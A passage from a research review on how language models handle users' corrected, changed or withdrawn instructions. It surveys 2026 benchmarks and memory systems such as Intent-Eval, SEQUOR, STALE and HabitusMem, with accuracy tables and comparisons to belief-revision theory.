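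Comparing the four conditions avoids this problem because the underlying tasks are the same. An accepted change lowers scores by 5.5 points compared with an uninterrupted conversation, but two harmless questions already lower them by 4.4. Most of the drop may therefore come from the extra discussion rather than the replacement itself. A change that the user suggests and then rejects lowers scores more, by 8.1 points, even though the model only has to continue as before.

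The models also make these mistakes without a long conversation. When Chen and colleagues added the suggestion and its acceptance to the end of a single message, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.1%. When they added a suggestion and a rejection instead, it fell from 91.7% to 84.2%.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also found that replacing a detail lowers accuracy only slightly by itself. They put a task with a known answer at the end of a conversation and write earlier messages that lead up to it. A user who ends up wanting a restaurant in Brooklyn might first ask for one in New York. The user may also withhold details until later, or switch from one task to a related one, such as from finding a restaurant to booking it. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.5.

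| What happens in the conversation | Mathematics | Databases | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user states everything in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| The user reveals details later, twice | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| The user replaces details, twice | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| The user switches task, twice | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All six of these events | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

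Replacing details lowers accuracy by two to four points in three of the columns. The rise in the software column is two tasks out of 50. Task switches are much harder in mathematics and databases, where the model has to drop most of the earlier conversation but keep the parts that still matter. Tack and colleagues also asked an older model, GPT-5.1, to describe what the user currently wanted after each turn of the mathematics conversations. GPT-5.1 was right 96% of the time with two replaced details and 82% of the time with two task switches.

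Models tend to follow an instruction less often as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of 50 turns in which the user sets rules for the form of the answers, such as a ban on pronouns. When the user gives one rule at the start and never changes it, accuracy (the share of replies that follow the rule) falls by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. When the user replaces the rule every five or ten turns, accuracy returns to about its initial level with each new rule, but then tends to fall faster than before. Accuracy falls most when the user keeps adding rules, up to three, while the earlier ones still apply. The average drop is then 63%, and the drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models, is 40%.

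This suggests that, in the invoice example, an assistant is more likely to lose an older instruction that still applies than the new rate of 120. One such instruction is the separate rate of 80 for travel time, which the user has had no reason to repeat.

### Old and rejected values in the answers

Chen and colleagues examined cases where a model answered correctly in the uninterrupted conversation but incorrectly after a change. Across ten models, there were 748 such errors after rejected changes, and 60% of them contained the rejected value. There were 649 after accepted changes, and 31% of those contained the replaced value.

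GPT-5.6 Luna made an error of the first kind. The problem was how much more one person earns than another if each completes 20 tasks, the first at $0.80 a task and the second at $0.50. The user suggested changing the first rate to $0.90 and then withdrew the suggestion, but the model still used it and answered $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite error. The user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of a $2,400 paycheck, and the model still deducted 20%.

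Chen and colleagues describe this pattern as confusing what the user has mentioned with what is in effect. The percentages only partly support this description. Their automatic check searches the whole reply, including explanations, so it also counts replies that mention the old value only to reject it. More than two-thirds of the errors after accepted changes don't contain the old value at all, so they must have another cause.

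Accuracy falls further when the user changes their mind repeatedly. In tests on four of the models, four rounds of clarification lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while four suggestions that the user made and then rejected lowered it by 20.8. Four rounds of further questions after the user had decided lowered it by another 2.7 points if the user had rejected the change and 3.5 if they had accepted it.

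In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how an instruction was reached when the final instruction is the same. They took five changes from real software projects and wrote several histories for each, all ending in identical requirements. In one project, for example, a program must report an error if a required password is missing but return a default value if an optional one is missing. One history states both rules at once, while another starts with a request for the old behaviour and then replaces it.

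On average, the history made almost no difference. The coding agents succeeded in 78.8% of attempts when they received the requirements directly, and in 78.7% with the other histories. But Wu and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which an agent had succeeded with the direct version and had completed a run with each of four other histories. In 35 of these cases, the agent failed with at least one of the four.

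| History | Failures in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| The user repeats the requirements | 19 |
| The user withdraws a temporary requirement | 13 |
| The user gives the requirements in parts | 11 |
| The user replaces an old requirement | 8 |

Chance alone could produce a result like this. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that coding agents don't perform identically each time, and each case gave the agent four more opportunities to fail. The table lists 51 failures in 400 runs, or about 13%. If every run had a 13% chance of failing regardless of its history, about 42 of the 100 cases would include at least one failure, more than the 35 observed. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that replacing requirements is a special source of error. Repeating a requirement, which changes nothing, came with more than twice as many failures as replacing one.

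### Training and reminders

Since models do much better when they receive a task in one message, Chen and colleagues used this ability to train them. They make two copies of a model, a student that receives the whole conversation and a teacher that receives a single message stating the task as it stands after the user's decision. The student writes an answer, and training brings its probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's. After training, the student works without the teacher.

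The method raised mean accuracy across four open models from 40.3% to 51.1%. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's correct answers.

| Condition | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training with the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Clarification | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Accepted change | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
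| Rejected change | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |

The method improves on ordinary fine-tuning most for accepted changes and not at all for rejected ones. Its largest gains over the untrained models, 21.5 points on average, are in the tool tasks, where correcting a single value is often enough to fix a wrong answer.

After an accepted change, the teacher writes that the chef bought two bags, without mentioning four, so the student learns to answer as if the new detail had been there from the beginning. This works well for a question with only one answer, given at the end. For the invoices it could be harmful, because an assistant that behaved as if the rate had always been 120 couldn't explain three invoices at 100.

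When Tack and colleagues restated everything the user currently wanted at each turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database tasks in conversations with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved with a single message. Such a reminder also leaves out what the user used to want. Wu and colleagues instead propose a ledger that would keep every requirement and mark it as active, superseded or cancelled before the agent writes any code. They haven't tested whether it would help.

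### Work done under the old instruction

Intent-Eval scores only the final answer. A model that replaces four bags with two gets full marks regardless of its earlier output, and it has no earlier work to repair. The user also accepts changes without giving a reason, in words like "Let it change as proposed", which fit either reading. In the onion problem, the correction reading is more natural, because a completed purchase can't shrink from four bags to two. When the user renames a function in a program, a change of mind is at least as likely. A model doesn't need to distinguish the two readings to answer correctly, because the right final answer is the same for both.

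Tack and colleagues call a replaced detail a "revision" but define it as a change in what the user wants, so in this report's terms they test the change reading. They too score only the last turn. Their software tasks come closest to involving past work, because the agent submits code, receives another message and continues. Code it wrote for a replaced detail could still be there at the end and make a test fail, but the score doesn't separate this from other failures. GPT-5.1 scored 0 on these tasks with all six events, mainly because it used up the 100 tool calls allowed per turn.

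SpecPath gives each agent the complete history before it starts and a fresh copy of the software to work on, so that code from an earlier stage can't influence the result. Knowing whether the old requirement was a mistake wouldn't help an agent in this position.

Canaverde and colleagues, by contrast, have another model score each reply by the rules in force at that turn. If the user replaces a rule at turn 11, a reply at turn 8 that followed the old rule still counts as correct. Each new rule therefore applies only from the turn when it is given, as on the change reading. The test does not cover a user who says at turn 11 that all the earlier replies should have followed the new rule.

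### Changes that the user never announces

An assistant that remembers a user across conversations has a harder problem, because people don't usually report that something they said months ago is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that become invalid although nobody denies them. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day and later mentions having broken a leg, or a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up the utilities in a new apartment in Portland.

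The benchmark contains 400 such pairs of statements, which the researchers hide among unrelated conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In half of the pairs, both statements are about the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, the new statement is about one fact and has consequences for another, as the broken leg does for the commute. Chao and colleagues ask three questions about each pair:

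- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question that takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- An ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as one for a commuting plan for the week.

The table compares two language models with CUPMEM, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built, running on the older and smaller GPT-4o mini.

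| Question | What the new statement is about | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The same fact | 35.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Old fact taken for granted | The same fact | 2.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary request | The same fact | 29.0% | 71.0% | 32.0% |
| Direct question | A related fact | 9.0% | 69.0% | 89.0% |
| Old fact taken for granted | A related fact | 2.0% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
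| Ordinary request | A related fact | 17.0% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| All questions | Both kinds | 15.7% | 55.2% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always answers that the user has left Seattle, but it applies this fact less reliably in ordinary requests. If a question assumes the old fact, the model usually answers as if it were still true. An assistant could therefore identify a rate as out of date when asked about it, yet still use it when a user writes, "Add up this month's hours at the usual 100."

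Some of the scoring is open to question. In one pair, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The benchmark counts this as a move away from Portland, but the user could just as well be on holiday. The questions that assume an old fact are also debatable. If a real user said they ride every day, this would be the latest evidence about their cycling, and the leg might have healed. A good reply might mention the injury and ask about it, although nothing in the benchmark suggests a recovery.

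Memory systems often fail here even when they find the right information. LightMem, for example, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of both the direct questions and the questions that assumed the old fact. When it retrieved the new statement for a question that assumed the old fact, it still answered wrongly 99% of the time. The problem starts when LightMem stores the new statement. In 60.5% of cases, the old statement was among the three most closely related entries in memory at that point, but LightMem identified only 3.3% of these old entries as needing change. Memory then held both statements, with nothing to show which was current.

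CUPMEM makes this decision when the new statement arrives. It looks for old entries that the statement might affect, including entries about other facts, and keeps each one, replaces it, marks it as stale or marks the current value as unknown. The last option is useful after the broken leg, because the user has probably stopped cycling but hasn't said how they now get to work. Belief update can also leave an agent without the old belief or a replacement for it. CUPMEM's accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the same language model without a memory system. It does best on questions that ask about or assume the old fact, but falls well short of Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests.

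Chao and colleagues test only the change reading. Their definition excludes any pair in which the user corrects the earlier statement. In the cycling example, the user did cycle to work before the accident. CUPMEM reflects this restriction, since it can store an old entry as formerly true but has no label for an entry that was never true.

### Records that carry a status

Lu and colleagues, whose account of a hidden and changing want is the basis for the filter that weighs the two readings, also built a memory system called HabitusMem. One language model reads the user's history and current request, then writes a short list of records for a second model, which answers the request. Each record contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and a status. The status can be active, superseded (the user now prefers something else) or retracted (the user has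 asked the assistant to stop using the claim).

In an appendix, Lu and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction as the one between the two readings. They write that a correction changes what the assistant believes happened, whereas a new preference changes what the user currently wants. They separate both from a request to stop using a piece of information, which may still be true. HabitusMem has separate statuses for new preferences and for requests to stop using information, but none for corrections. If the user writes "The rate is 120", it can mark the rate of 100 as superseded, but not as wrong from the start. Its records also lack a field for the period in which a claim held, which a record with two timelines would have. However, the system keeps the user's original messages and rewrites its records from them for each new request, so a later version could recover the difference if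 the user had made it clear.

Lu and colleagues compared HabitusMem with five other memory systems on two benchmarks, using two models to answer the requests. On PersonaMem-v2, which has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users' preferences, HabitusMem scored 53.7% with Qwen3.5 and 48.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, in each case more than four points above the best of the other five. Giving the models the user's entire history raised the scores to 56.9% and just over 52%, but required about 60 times as much text. On VitaBench 2.0, which tests tasks such as ordering a delivery, an assistant using HabitusMem succeeded in all four attempts on about 13% of tasks with either model, slightly more than the 13.0% and 11.0% achieved with the full history.

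These gains come mainly from choosing records that fit the current request. Without the request, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell to about 40% with one model and 34% with the other. Removing the evidence, scope and status from the records lowered accuracy by less than two points. When Lu and colleagues left out the part of training that teaches the system to revise its records as new messages arrive, accuracy rose slightly with one model and fell slightly with the other.

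They also tested the status field directly. For each of ten topics, they wrote three versions of a user's history, with a preference still active in one, replaced in another and retracted in the third. The question and the possible answers were the same in all three. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten.

| Status of the preference | Full records, Qwen | Full records, DeepSeek | Plain records, Qwen |
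|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Superseded | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Retracted | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With only ten topics, a difference of one or two answers means little, but the result for retracted preferences is clear. HabitusMem had marked the preference as retracted in all ten records, and the models that read those records still used it in most cases. A fourth status for mistaken claims would be easy to add, but this result suggests that a label won't be enough unless the model that acts on the records has also learned what the label implies.

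### Giving a model both readings

None of these experiments gives a model the same new instruction once as a correction and once as a change. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) comes closer in its aims, since it is designed to distinguish users who change their opinion in response to new evidence from users who drift towards a view because the model keeps nudging them. In tests of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those that adapted most to the user resisted drift poorly, while those that kept more closely to facts tended to miss genuine changes of opinion.

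But a change based on evidence can fit either reading. Someone who reads new research about a treatment may decide that their earlier opinion was a mistake, or that it was reasonable given what doctors knew at the time. Accountants make a similar distinction between correcting an error and changing an estimate, but *BeliefShift* does not.

Researchers could test both readings with a small change to Intent-Eval. Its rejected and accepted changes start from the same suggestion and differ only in the user's decision. A new pair could share the instruction "The rate is 120" and differ only in the reason for it. One user would have misread the contract, and the other would have just signed a new one. The assistant would need to have sent some invoices already, and the score would have to cover what it then did or said about them. An assistant that bills correctly from then on but treats the old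 invoices the same way in both versions would fail one of them.

The formal postulates could also serve as tests of language models. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, argue that the theory of belief revision is now mature enough to build into real agents. They describe obstacles including the amount of computation that exact methods require and the lack of guidance on where an agent should get its ranking of beliefs. Theorists still separate revision from update much as Katsuno and Mendelzon did, for instance in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026).

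Some of the experiments resemble tests of individual postulates. Both sets of postulates require an agent to believe the input, and Claude Sonnet 5 broke this rule, at least in its answer, when it kept the car payment at 20%. Both also require that wording make no difference. Chen and colleagues found a gap of almost six points between revised tasks that the user stated directly and the same tasks reached through a suggestion and an acceptance.

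Revision and update share these two requirements, so a model's failure to meet them doesn't show which operation it is closer to. To find out, researchers would need cases where revision and update give different results, such as the book and the magazine or, for instructions, the messages about Finance. They could keep the starting facts the same and vary only whether the new information is about a situation that stayed the same or one that changed.

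Such a test would have to question the model about its beliefs as well as observe its actions. In *STALE*, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised outdated facts more often than it acted on the new ones. A model that sent the report to the wrong department might have drawn the wrong conclusion about Legal or failed to act on the right one.
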